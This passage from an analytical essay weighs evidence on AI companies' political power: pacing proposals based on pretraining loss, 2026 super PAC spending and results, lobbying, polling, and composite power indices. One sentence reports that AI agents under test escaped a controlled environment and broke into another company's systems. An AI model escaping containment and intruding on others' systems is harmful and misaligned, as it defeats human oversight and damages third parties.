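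The companies also disagreed about the yardstick. Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. A lower figure means better prediction. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that this measure, also known as pretraining loss, is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. Figures from Kaplan's reply, as IT之家 reports them, set OpenAI's loss beside a general capability score that Anthropic uses:

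| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on pretraining loss set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. This is because reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good answers, can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. A limit on loss alone could push companies to rely more on that stage.

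Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between laboratories. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company could cheat. For instance, it could presumably build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, though weaker than other ways of pacing.

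Kaplan would combine several measures, including outside auditors within companies and a delay before a company uses a new model internally. Anthropic already does both. If the industry adopted that list, Anthropic would have less to change than its competitors. That is a reason to watch whose criteria end up in a shared standard, though it doesn't make the list wrong.

Evidence that AI firms have made sacrifices is mixed. Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. It also notes that Anthropic's October stock market filing had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so there probably was some delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the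 announcement. An index provider was adding the stock that day, so the rise can't be attributed to Amodei's essay, but investors clearly didn't regard the delay as a disaster. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, which it says hurt its competitive position. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, connects that pause to a series of security incidents, which might have led OpenAI to pause regardless of Amodei's essay.

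The best evidence of influence so far concerns disclosure. AI companies rarely publish their pretraining loss, because competitors can use it to see where they stand. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had hesitated for that reason before publishing its own. Within about two weeks, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve and said that he was "responding in kind". Anthropic departed from the industry's usual practice, gave competitors useful information and cited OpenAI's release as its reason, and it is hard to think why else it would have released the figures that month. By this measure, OpenAI has influenced Anthropic's willingness to publish more than either company has influenced the other's speed.

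Campaigners for a different norm are competing with both. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. If Congress adopted a speed limit partly to head off a ban, Casar and Sanders would deserve some of the credit, even though they consider such a rule inadequate.

Pacing also depends on certain developers taking part, as the landmine norm depends on landmine producers. Two companies have endorsed pacing in some form, but many people assume that a slowdown fails unless Chinese developers join it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods, so an American slowdown would slow them somewhat too. If that is right, American companies could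 adopt the norm before China does without giving up their lead, and they would have a weaker excuse for refusing to slow down until China agrees.

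## Separating influence from the money and force behind it

Political scientists call it conversion when an actor uses one form of power to gain another. A company might convert money into influence over opinion by buying advertisements, then convert that influence into law by helping a friendly candidate win. If $10 million reliably buys a two-point rise in public support for whatever the buyer wants, the rise is a product of the buyer's economic power, and an assessor who records both the money and the rise counts the same power twice.

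Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the November 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its donors may have gained influence, but an assessment of their power should not count both that influence and the money they spent to get it.

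If two actors spend the same amount on the same goal and get different results, something besides money must explain the difference. An actor that changes opinion on almost no budget is stronger evidence that influence can be separate from money. Spending that fails, or that helps the other side, is evidence that money can't always buy influence. But each comparison can mislead. Two groups with equal budgets rarely face equally hard races, a message that cost its author nothing may spread because richer people promote it, and a losing candidate might have lost by more without the money.

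### Who spent what in 2026

American law lets a super PAC, a type of political committee, spend unlimited sums for or against candidates as long as it doesn't coordinate with them. Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI-related campaign spending in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter safeguards, and its funders include Amodei. Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to fight state regulation, as Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.

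The sums and results for the two networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Those for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which was the model for Leading the Future, come from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

| Network | Spent | Backed candidates who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
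| Public First | more than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Fairshake | $154.5 million | 86 of 93 |

Stan reports that White's own tracker shows only $79 million in AI super PAC spending. Much of the gap is probably because the tracker covers House and Senate seats, while Leading the Future also spent on a governor's race, and because Public First's total comes from the group itself.

Win rates can overstate a group's influence when it backs candidates who were likely to win anyway. Leading the Future and Public First appear to have spent equal amounts, and 85 per cent of Leading the Future's candidates won, compared with 59 per cent of Public First's, but Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. A group that backed 40 candidates with a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight with an even chance would expect 42 winners even if it changed no votes.

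Fairshake's record shows how much a group's win rate depends on which races it enters. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The AI networks mostly stayed out of close contests in November. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

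### New York's 12th district

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, in the Democratic primary for an open seat in Manhattan. Bores was the lead legislative sponsor of New York's AI safety law, which Governor Hochul had insisted on softening. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million for him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June, with about 35 per cent of the vote to Lasher's 39.

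Outside money on the two sides was nearly equal. The winning side's $8 million, against $19 million for the losing side, doesn't include at least $10 million in backing for Lasher's campaign from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Lasher also had the support of the governor and of the retiring congressman, his former employer.

Dahl's formula helps to show how little the victory establishes. When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10 per cent chance of winning, so his chance of losing was already 90 per cent. If those odds were right, and did not already allow for the attack, the most Leading the Future could have added to the probability of his defeat was:

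M = 1 − 0.90 = 0.10

By the day before the election, Bores's chance of winning had risen to 31 per cent. Attributing the whole change to the attack would give M = 0.69 − 0.90 = −0.21, which would mean that the $8 million had made his defeat less likely. There is some support for this. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reported early on that becoming the fund's first target had given Bores a boost, and Transformer thinks the attack drew in money from AI safety supporters. But Bores was also campaigning throughout, and his rivals were making mistakes. Neither number is a measurement of the attack's effect. A campaign could have measured the effect of its leaflets by mailing them to randomly chosen precincts and comparing the votes there with those in other precincts.

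Leading the Future also probably did not get what it wanted. Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI safety bill, as ThePrint notes, and he said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies. An assessor would record a success if the behaviour at stake is "Bores loses", but there is little sign of success if it is "the district's next member of Congress opposes strict AI regulation".

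ThePrint's column argues that the fund may have won anyway, because every American politician now knows that the industry will spend millions against someone it dislikes. This kind of deterrence is hard to detect, but an assessor could check whether state legislators planning to run for Congress sponsored fewer AI bills after the attack on Bores than colleagues with no such plans. The early evidence for the theory is mixed at best. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in Congress in November with Public First's help.

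Helping a candidate win does not guarantee that candidate's support. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulations that the fund's donors oppose. The fund may be better at stopping laws than passing them, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The new Congress's votes will test a prediction by Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which monitors election spending. He told Scripps News, in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), that the money would bring results once that Congress sat.

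### Spending that failed

Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost in a state Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", so the industry's support may have hurt her campaign. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan.

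Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, provides a closer comparison because the cryptocurrency industry opposed him twice. CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026) reports that the industry spent $40 million in 2024, when Brown lost by 3.8 points, and $64 million in 2026, when he won by 4.2 points. Fairshake claimed credit for the first result, and White notes that it has said much less about the second.

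Neither result isolates the effect of money. In 2026 voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran, and a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections anyway, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. Brown might have won by six points if the industry had spent nothing. But the two elections show that $64 million could not guarantee the result, so the industry fails the test of whether an actor can buy influence at will. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, did no better in Texas, where he spent $205 million and his candidate for the Senate lost.

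CBS News, in *Conservative donors injected record cash into the midterms. It didn't pay off* (2026), cites research on thousands of House races since 2000 that found a significant positive relationship between spending and the chance of winning. But donors prefer likely winners, so some of this relationship exists because being likely to win attracts money. In 1994, the economist Steven Levitt got around this problem by studying House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so their personal appeal stayed roughly the same while their budgets changed. He estimated that a challenger's spending had about a tenth of the effect that earlier studies had found.

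Political spending can also reduce a firm's support among its own employees. Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI's staff protested, according to NDTV Profit. A company whose engineers can easily find other jobs therefore can't turn all its wealth into political influence, even if every advertisement works.

### Lobbying, media and policy work

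Companies have to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each was a record for the company. The $7.5 million in the headline comes from a watchdog group and differs from the sum of these figures because Nvidia follows a different accounting rule from the other two. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026. Google still regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

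AI companies spend very little on lobbying relative to their wealth. OpenAI spent about $3.75 million in the first nine months of 2026, less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of its computing commitments for the year. *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, 2003) drew attention to this pattern. If companies could buy policies worth billions at these prices, they would presumably buy far more of them. Either lobbying achieves little, or a small budget is enough to get a hearing and more money adds nothing. In both cases a company's wealth would be a poor guide to its influence in Congress. The AI industry has failed to persuade Congress to forbid state AI laws, one of its main aims, according to Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026).

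Nvidia and Anthropic spend about the same on lobbying, and both lobby on export controls for chips. Nvidia has argued against tighter controls on sales to China, and Anthropic has argued for them. If Congress sided with one of them, their lobbying budgets could not explain why. Other resources might, since Nvidia is worth about $6 trillion and its chief executive can get a meeting with the president.

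Buying a media company is a more direct way to convert money into influence. Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022, renamed it X and merged it into xAI in 2025. OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about technology, in April 2026. Owners can change what an outlet publishes or promotes, so buying one reliably gives them a power base, but whether they gain influence depends on the audience. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, the feed algorithm moved some users' opinions but not their party loyalty, and Musk's candidate in Texas lost even though Musk owned X.

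Companies also pay for policy work. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit behind the Public First super PACs. The company says the money is for public education and policy, and that the group cannot use it to influence elections, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). Leading the Future also has a non-profit arm, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

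Anthropic's first $20 million donation to Public First couldn't be used to influence elections. Many news outlets assumed it would pay for campaign advertisements, and neither Anthropic nor the group corrected them until a reporter asked. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* argues that the mistake helped Public First, because politicians believed that a wealthy ally would defend them if they supported regulation. That belief is a form of economic power, since it depends on what people think a company could pay for. The company has this power without spending the money, as long as the belief lasts.

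### What Americans think of the pace of AI

In five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 per cent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) includes the wording of each poll.

| Poll | Dates and sample | What the question asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Should companies stop, slow down, keep pace or move faster? The first two options ended "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% stop or slow down |
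| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
| Fox News | 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or about right? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Should companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% stop or slow down |

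The polls by Quinnipiac and CBS took place about a week apart and differ by 22 points, far more than their margins of error. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to slow AI down and a time when the slowdown would end, while CBS's included neither. Another September poll asked about a pause, which 48 per cent supported and 31 per cent opposed, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). An assessor can safely say that more Americans want AI slower than want it faster, but the exact share depends on how the question is worded.

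The AI industry is extremely rich and unpopular, so wealth does not produce public approval by itself. This is weaker evidence about whether the industry could buy approval, because its super PACs have mostly spent their money on other things. For example, the first advertisement from the super PAC Leading the Future praised a Texas candidate as a Trump conservative and referred to beating China, but did not mention AI directly.

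Money from its critics doesn't explain the AI industry's unpopularity either. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) cites national polls by Change Research on building data centres locally. Support fell from 51 per cent of voters in March 2025 to about a quarter in April 2026, while opposition rose from 26 to 65 per cent. Public First's super PACs had reported spending only $3.48 million by that spring. Voters may have reacted to their electricity bills, in which case even a change this large is not evidence of anyone's influence.

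### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that they were "gambling with our lives". The thread had nearly 76 million views within hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). The total passed 100 million within days, which was more attention than Leading the Future ever got with its $54 million.

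Coxon had hardly any following of his own, but he had help. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he asked people in the AI safety community for advice before he resigned, and that researchers at non-profit groups then spread his statements. Some of those groups have wealthy funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some of his credibility also came from his job at Anthropic, one of the companies he was criticising, and a stranger with the same opinions would have had fewer readers. But money can't explain most of the response he got, because the same groups had publicised warnings for years, including some from much more famous researchers, without getting a similar one.

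It is harder to show that the attention changed policy. Senator Ted Cruz said he had read the whole thread and found it highly concerning, but he and Bernie Sanders were already working on AI legislation. Representative Ted Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" in the case for a bill he already supported. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the debate onto the same bill. To confirm that, an assessor would need to know whether the senators were already negotiating in August.

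Better evidence would be a legislator who opposed a binding rule before 8 September, supported it afterwards even though this hurt them politically, and gave Coxon's warning as a reason in a private message or staff memo written at the time. Successive drafts of a bill would also help, if a provision Coxon had called for appeared only in the later ones. Amodei called for a slower pace within days of the resignation, so a dated early draft of his essay would show whether he had already planned to.

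The assessor would also have to rule out other causes, such as the approaching election and an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a controlled environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Polls are little help with the timing, because only one of the five predates the resignation, and it asked a different question from the rest. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* does make a like-for-like comparison, and finds that concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and barely changed among conservatives. But the comparison starts in 2023, so the rise can't be attributed to one week in September.

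### State media and foreign opinion

Governments also spend money to reach audiences, and China runs a large foreign broadcasting operation. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience That the "China Model" Is Superior* (2025), by the political scientist Daniel Mattingly and colleagues, tested how well its output persuades people. The study randomly assigned more than 6,000 people in 19 countries to see real messages from the Chinese government's foreign media, the American government's, both or neither. In the control group, 16 per cent preferred China's political model to America's, compared with 54 per cent of those who saw the Chinese messages. The American messages also persuaded people, but those who saw both sets moved towards China on balance.

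The experiment gave the two governments equal airtime, so the size of their broadcasting budgets can't explain why one persuaded more people than the other. This suggests that persuasiveness is partly independent of money. It may still depend on a country's material resources, because the Chinese messages convinced people that the Communist Party delivers growth and stability, and a poor and chaotic country could not have made the same case.

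Money matters more outside the experiment, where a government has to find its own viewers. If 2 per cent of a country's people watched such messages (an invented figure), a rise of 38 points among them would move national opinion by 0.02 × 38, or about 0.8 points. A government can pay to reach a larger share of people. The researchers measured opinions straight after the viewing, and the effect probably fades, as it does with chatbots.

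Military strength seems to add little to this kind of persuasion. Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Kelly Matush, in *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* (2021), studied 86 visits by leaders of nine countries to 38 others. They compared people Gallup happened to interview just before each visit with those it interviewed just after. Approval of the visiting country's leadership rose, and in most cases visitors with stronger militaries had no advantage. The visits still required a state and a press corps to cover them, so this is evidence that the effect doesn't depend on military strength, not that it requires no resources at all.

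Goldsmith and Horiuchi's earlier study, *In Search of Soft Power* (2012), concluded that foreign opinion affects policy when the public cares about the issue. It tested whether governments ignore their publics, as Layne argued they often can, which would make foreign opinion matter much less. The study combined surveys from 58 countries with their governments' actions in 2003, the year of the Turkish vote, and controlled for several measures of hard power. Governments were more likely to commit troops to Iraq where the public thought better of American foreign policy, and the effect was large. Opinion had much smaller effects on policies towards the International Criminal Court and votes in the UN General Assembly.

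This is some of the best evidence that taking opinion into account improves predictions, because it covers many countries rather than a few chosen to suit an argument. However, it covers only one, unusual year. Decisions to send troops could also have partly shaped opinion, since a government that had already decided to send them had a strong reason to praise the United States to its own voters. Polls taken before a government announced its position would therefore be a better basis for the forecast than later polls.

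## Combining the measures without counting the same power twice

An actor's computing capacity, its effect on users' opinions and its influence on other countries' laws are measured in different units, but the person who asked for the assessment will often want a single answer. A composite index provides one by converting every result to a common scale and taking a weighted average. A profile reports each form of power separately and leaves the weighing to the reader. An assessor can also ask experts for an overall judgement.

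| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite index | Anyone can repeat the calculation and follow it over time | Somebody has to choose the weights | Comparing many similar actors on one kind of question |
| Profile | An actor's weak points stay visible | It gives no overall ranking | Deciding how to deal with a particular actor |
| Expert judgement | It can cover skill, resolve and new situations | Experts can share a mistake, and their reasoning is hard to check | Filling gaps in the data |

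A profile is the best default for AI firms and states, because firms and states are such different kinds of actors. Averaging makes more sense within one form of power. In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, Kitchen (2026) finds that averaging works best in economics, finance and technology, where the components are similar and usually have a price. Military forces are harder to add up, because the value of a warship relative to a cyber unit depends on the conflict.

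Even a simple economic figure can mislead when it is used to measure overall power. In 2014 Nigeria's statisticians revised how they calculated GDP, which raised the total by 89 per cent. Kitchen notes that the country would have become almost twice as powerful by many formulas for national power.

### Baldwin's warnings

Power has no common measure like price, which lets a shopper compare a car with a haircut. The American political scientist David Baldwin explains this in *Power and International Relations*, where he compares the search for the most powerful state overall to ranking a golfer, a swimmer and a weightlifter without naming a sport.

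The same resource can also help an actor in one setting and harm it in another. Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) gives the example of nuclear weapons, which deter attacks but make it harder for the United States to get one of its citizens elected UN Secretary-General. A composite index can't represent this, because having more of a resource always raises the score. The AI industry's money seems to have been this kind of liability in South Carolina's Senate race.

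Baldwin also distrusted the usual excuse for a failed prediction, that the stronger side had good cards and played them badly. He thought it more likely that the analyst had misjudged the cards, like someone admiring a strong bridge hand in a game of poker. If an actor with a high score keeps losing, an assessor should check whether the index counts the right resources before blaming the actor's lack of nerve.

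Baldwin still recommended measuring power, but over stated targets on stated issues, for instance by how likely the target is to comply, how fast it does so and how many other options it has. He considered the Composite Index of National Capability more useful than most indices because researchers usually apply it to military questions. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly specifies the targets, though not what anyone wants them to do. Crivellaro reports in *Australia climbs ranks of Southeast Asian influence* that the institute ranks ten outside partners by their importance to the 11 countries of Southeast Asia.

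### The AI Power Disparity Index

Kim and colleagues tried to design an index that would avoid these problems. They start from a pair of actors and describe A's power over B with six entries:

power of A over B = (bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

Bases, means and scope have the meanings Dahl gave them, and degree is Dahl's M, the change in the probability of each response. The costs are what A spends to exert influence and what the demand costs B. B's power over A needs a separate set of entries.

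Kim and colleagues have not filled in the entries for any real pair, but the dispute over Claude shows what they might look like:

| Entry | The Defense Department's power over Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Bases | Military contracts and legal authority over suppliers |
| Means | An ultimatum, then the supply chain risk designation |
| Scope | Dropping the last two restrictions on military use |
| Degree | Unknown, though Anthropic had not dropped them by late November 2026 |
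| Cost to the Department | Replacing Claude and defending the designation in two courts |
| Cost to Anthropic | Billions of dollars in lost business, by its own account |

The last entry exposes an ambiguity in how Kim and colleagues define the cost to B. Their text defines it as the cost of complying, but the caption to their diagram defines it as the cost of refusing. Anthropic's billions are the cost of refusing. Complying might have taken little money but lost it some staff and damaged its reputation. An index would need both figures. The cost of refusing shows how much A can punish B. The cost of complying matters because some scholars would credit A with more power if B gave up something important than if B gave up something minor.

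Kim and colleagues call it "futile" to look for one number that describes an actor's total power over everyone else, because a company may be strong against a university and weak against a government. The entries are also hard to compare, since one actor may have larger bases while another has better means. They do allow combining the pairs into an overall profile of each actor, which they propose to publish alongside the figures for each pair and a written report.

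This much detail takes a lot of work. The proposal begins with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. They form 12 one-way relationships, which require 72 entries. Kim and colleagues suggest that the final index might split the technology sector into ten actors, which would make 13 actors, 156 relationships and 936 entries, even if each relationship concerned only one kind of behaviour.

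To settle what to measure, they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers stop changing. Anonymity is especially useful here because some participants have power over others. A campaigner, for example, may hesitate to contradict a famous professor or a company that funds research. But anonymity doesn't remove self-interest, and technology companies would be helping to define the measure of their own power.

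The proposal is a framework and contains no scores. A handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists ten steps for building an index. Kim and colleagues have taken the first, working out the theory, but have yet to choose data, set weights or test the results. The entry for degree will probably be the hardest to fill, because it requires estimating what each target would have done anyway.

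Kim and colleagues conclude that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups. Their evidence is cheaper hardware, growing private investment and more capable models, all of which they classify as bases of power. The conclusion may well be right, but they reach it by inferring power from resources, which they warn against.

### Rankings that include influence

Several organisations already publish rankings that combine influence with other measures. The most transparent is the Lowy Institute's Asia Power Index, which covers 27 countries and territories and uses 131 indicators. According to the institute's *What is Power?*, economic capability and military capability each have a weight of 17.5 per cent, and economic relationships 15 per cent. Resilience, future resources, defence networks, diplomatic influence and cultural influence have 10 per cent each.

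Most of what Lowy counts as influence is not an effect on anyone. The diplomatic score includes the number of embassies and the size of contributions to the United Nations and development banks, both of which a rich country can afford more easily. The cultural score includes online searches, global brands and foreign students. Two diplomatic indicators come closer to measuring outcomes: how often other countries vote the same way at the UN, and experts' judgements of how effectively leaders pursue their interests. But countries may vote together because they already agreed, in which case M is zero.

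The index also counts some wealth more than once. GDP is part of economic capability, and forecast GDP is part of future resources. Future resources also include a projection from each country's current scores for economic capability, military capability and resilience. The effective weight of a large economy is therefore well above 17.5 per cent.

The Lowy Institute says that its data affect the rankings more than its weights do, and it lets users change the weights to check this. The claim is more convincing for the United States and China, which score 80.5 and 73.7 in the Institute's *Asia Power Index* (2025), than for India and Japan, which score 40.0 and 38.8. If a user moved 10 percentage points of weight from one measure to another, Japan would overtake India only if its score relative to India's were more than 12 points higher on the second measure than on the first, because 0.10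 × 12 equals the 1.2-point gap between them. China would need a difference of more than 68 points to overtake the United States, which is much less likely on a 100-point scale.

Brand Finance, a consultancy that values brands, produces the Global Soft Power Index using a survey of more than 150,000 people. In its *Soft Power Index 2026* (2026), perceived influence makes up 30 per cent of a country's score, and familiarity and reputation make up 10 per cent each. The other half comes from 35 attributes, such as "friendly" and "advanced in science".

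Familiarity measures only how well known a country is. For influence, respondents rate how influential a country is in their own country, but not whether it gets its way by attraction, money or threats. This may help explain why Russia ranks 14th of 193 countries, ahead of Australia, and why North Korea rose 12 places to 63rd, ahead of Estonia. The United States fell to 26th for reputation but kept first place overall because it still led on familiarity and influence.

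The attributes make up half of the score, and Brand Finance weights them by how well they predict influence and reputation, which are in the other half. The strongest predictor is a "strong and stable economy", so an assessor who added this index to a measure of GDP would count the economy twice, the second time as survey respondents perceive it. Brand Finance also asks respondents whether they would recommend a country as a place to invest, work, study, visit or buy from. Their answers are closer to behaviour than fame is, but Brand Finance leaves them out of the score.

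Stanford University's ranking is narrower and measures the strength of each country's AI industry and research. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes 42 indicators in eight groups for 36 countries, and the 2025 edition uses a shorter list. Stanford's AI Index team sets the default weights, which users can change, according to Stanford HAI's *Global Vibrancy Tool*. The indicators include journal articles, private investment and the number of AI laws passed, but the count of laws doesn't measure whether other countries copied them. The results are better described as an inventory of power bases than as *Global AI Power Rankings*, the name Stanford has used to promote them.

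All three rankings put the United States ahead of China, but by very different margins. The lead is 6.8 points in Lowy's index, 1.4 in Brand Finance's and almost 42 in Stanford's. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives the Stanford scores as 78.60 for the United States and 36.95 for China. The three rankings use different units, so an average of their scores would have no clear meaning.

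When different measures of power produce the same ranking, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. *The Balance of Power and War*, a guide to measures of state power, notes that the common ones correlate strongly, so the choice between them rarely changes a study's findings. But they could all share a mistake, particularly if they all draw on the size of the economy.

### How weights and averages change the answer

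In a hypothetical comparison, actor A is rich and persuasive but has almost no military power, while actor B is well armed but has little influence over opinion and norms. Which one ranks as more powerful can depend on the weight given to each kind of power.

| | Military | Economic | Influence | Average, equal weights | Average, influence doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80 | 60 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
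| B | 80 | 60 | 20 | 53.3 | 45.0 |

With equal weights, B leads. Doubling the weight on influence, so that it counts for half of the total and military and economic power for a quarter each, puts A ahead by 7.5 points. If military and economic power keep equal weights, the two actors tie when influence counts for about 38 per cent. B therefore leads when influence counts for 33 per cent and A leads when it counts for 40, but it would be hard to defend 33 against someone who preferred 40.

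The weights in an index set an exchange rate between kinds of power. With equal weights, a point of military power counts as much as a point of influence. If the weight on influence is doubled, it takes two points of military power to match one of influence. Baldwin said politics has no such exchange rate, so whoever builds the index has to make one up.

The type of average matters too. An ordinary average lets A's economic score make up for its military weakness. A geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, which penalises an actor for being very weak at anything:

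A = (10 × 80 × 60)^(1/3) ≈ 36.3

B = (80 × 60 × 20)^(1/3) ≈ 45.8

B's lead grows from 3.3 points to 9.5. Doubling the weight on influence still puts A ahead, by 41.2 to 37.2, but the two now tie when influence carries about 45 per cent of the total weight.

A geometric mean is suitable when an actor needs all the forms of power at once, as a country fighting a long war needs both an army and an economy to supply it. A geometric mean is a poor way to compare AI firms with states, because a firm with a military score of zero would get zero overall, however much money and influence it had.

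Overlap can matter more than the weights. Suppose A bought half of its influence with advertising, and the economic score already includes the money it can spend. Removing the duplicate cuts A's influence from 60 to 30. Its ordinary average falls to 40 with equal weights and to 37.5 with influence doubled, so A now ranks below B in both cases. Influence would need a weight of more than 71 per cent for A to rank above B again.

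### A routine for testing an index

An assessor who has to produce a composite score can test it in five steps.

1. State who is trying to get whom to do what, and drop any indicator that could not affect the answer. Steel output has no place in a question about who writes the standard for AI audits.
2. Trace each influence indicator back to what produced it. If it would disappear when the spending stopped, count either the money or the influence. A high correlation between two indicators is a reason to look for overlap but doesn't prove it, because rich actors may also be persuasive for other reasons.
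3. Recalculate the scores with many sets of weights, and with both kinds of average if both make sense.
4. Remove one indicator at a time, and then one actor at a time. Lowy scores each country by its distance from the best and worst performers, so a change in either can move everyone else's score.
5. Report how often each actor comes first. If the order changes within a range of weights that sensible people would accept, publish the profile and leave out the ranking.

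If each weight in the comparison of A and B varies in steps of 10 percentage points and never falls below 20 per cent, there are 15 possible sets of weights. Using the ordinary average, A leads in seven of them and B in eight, which is a good reason to drop the ranking. After the correction for bought influence, B leads in 14 and ties with A in one. In this case, an hour spent tracing A's advertising would be more useful than a long debate about weights.

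### What foreign policy experts expect

Some things that matter to power, such as a government's resolve, have no good indicator. For these, Kitchen recommends simulations, in which experts play the actors in a dispute and see how the others respond. Several rounds can show that a weaker actor gets its way because it cares more and keeps pressing its demands after the stronger one has lost interest. A survey is cheaper and reaches more people, but its respondents don't have to deal with an opponent.

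The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed about 350 experts between April and June 2026 on how AI would change the world by 2035. Three-quarters expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states, and almost 70 per cent thought AI labs would be the most powerful non-state actors (Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*).

The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, supports a more modest reading. It defined leverage as economic, political or military power, "or some combination of all three", so the answers don't show which form people had in mind. It asked about non-state actors in general, including armed groups and criminal networks, and then which type would gain the most, but never directly whether AI firms would gain leverage over states. If the same people answered both questions, at least about 45 per cent of them expected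 non-state actors to gain leverage and labs to gain the most (75 + 70 − 100). Even they didn't necessarily expect labs to become the most powerful.

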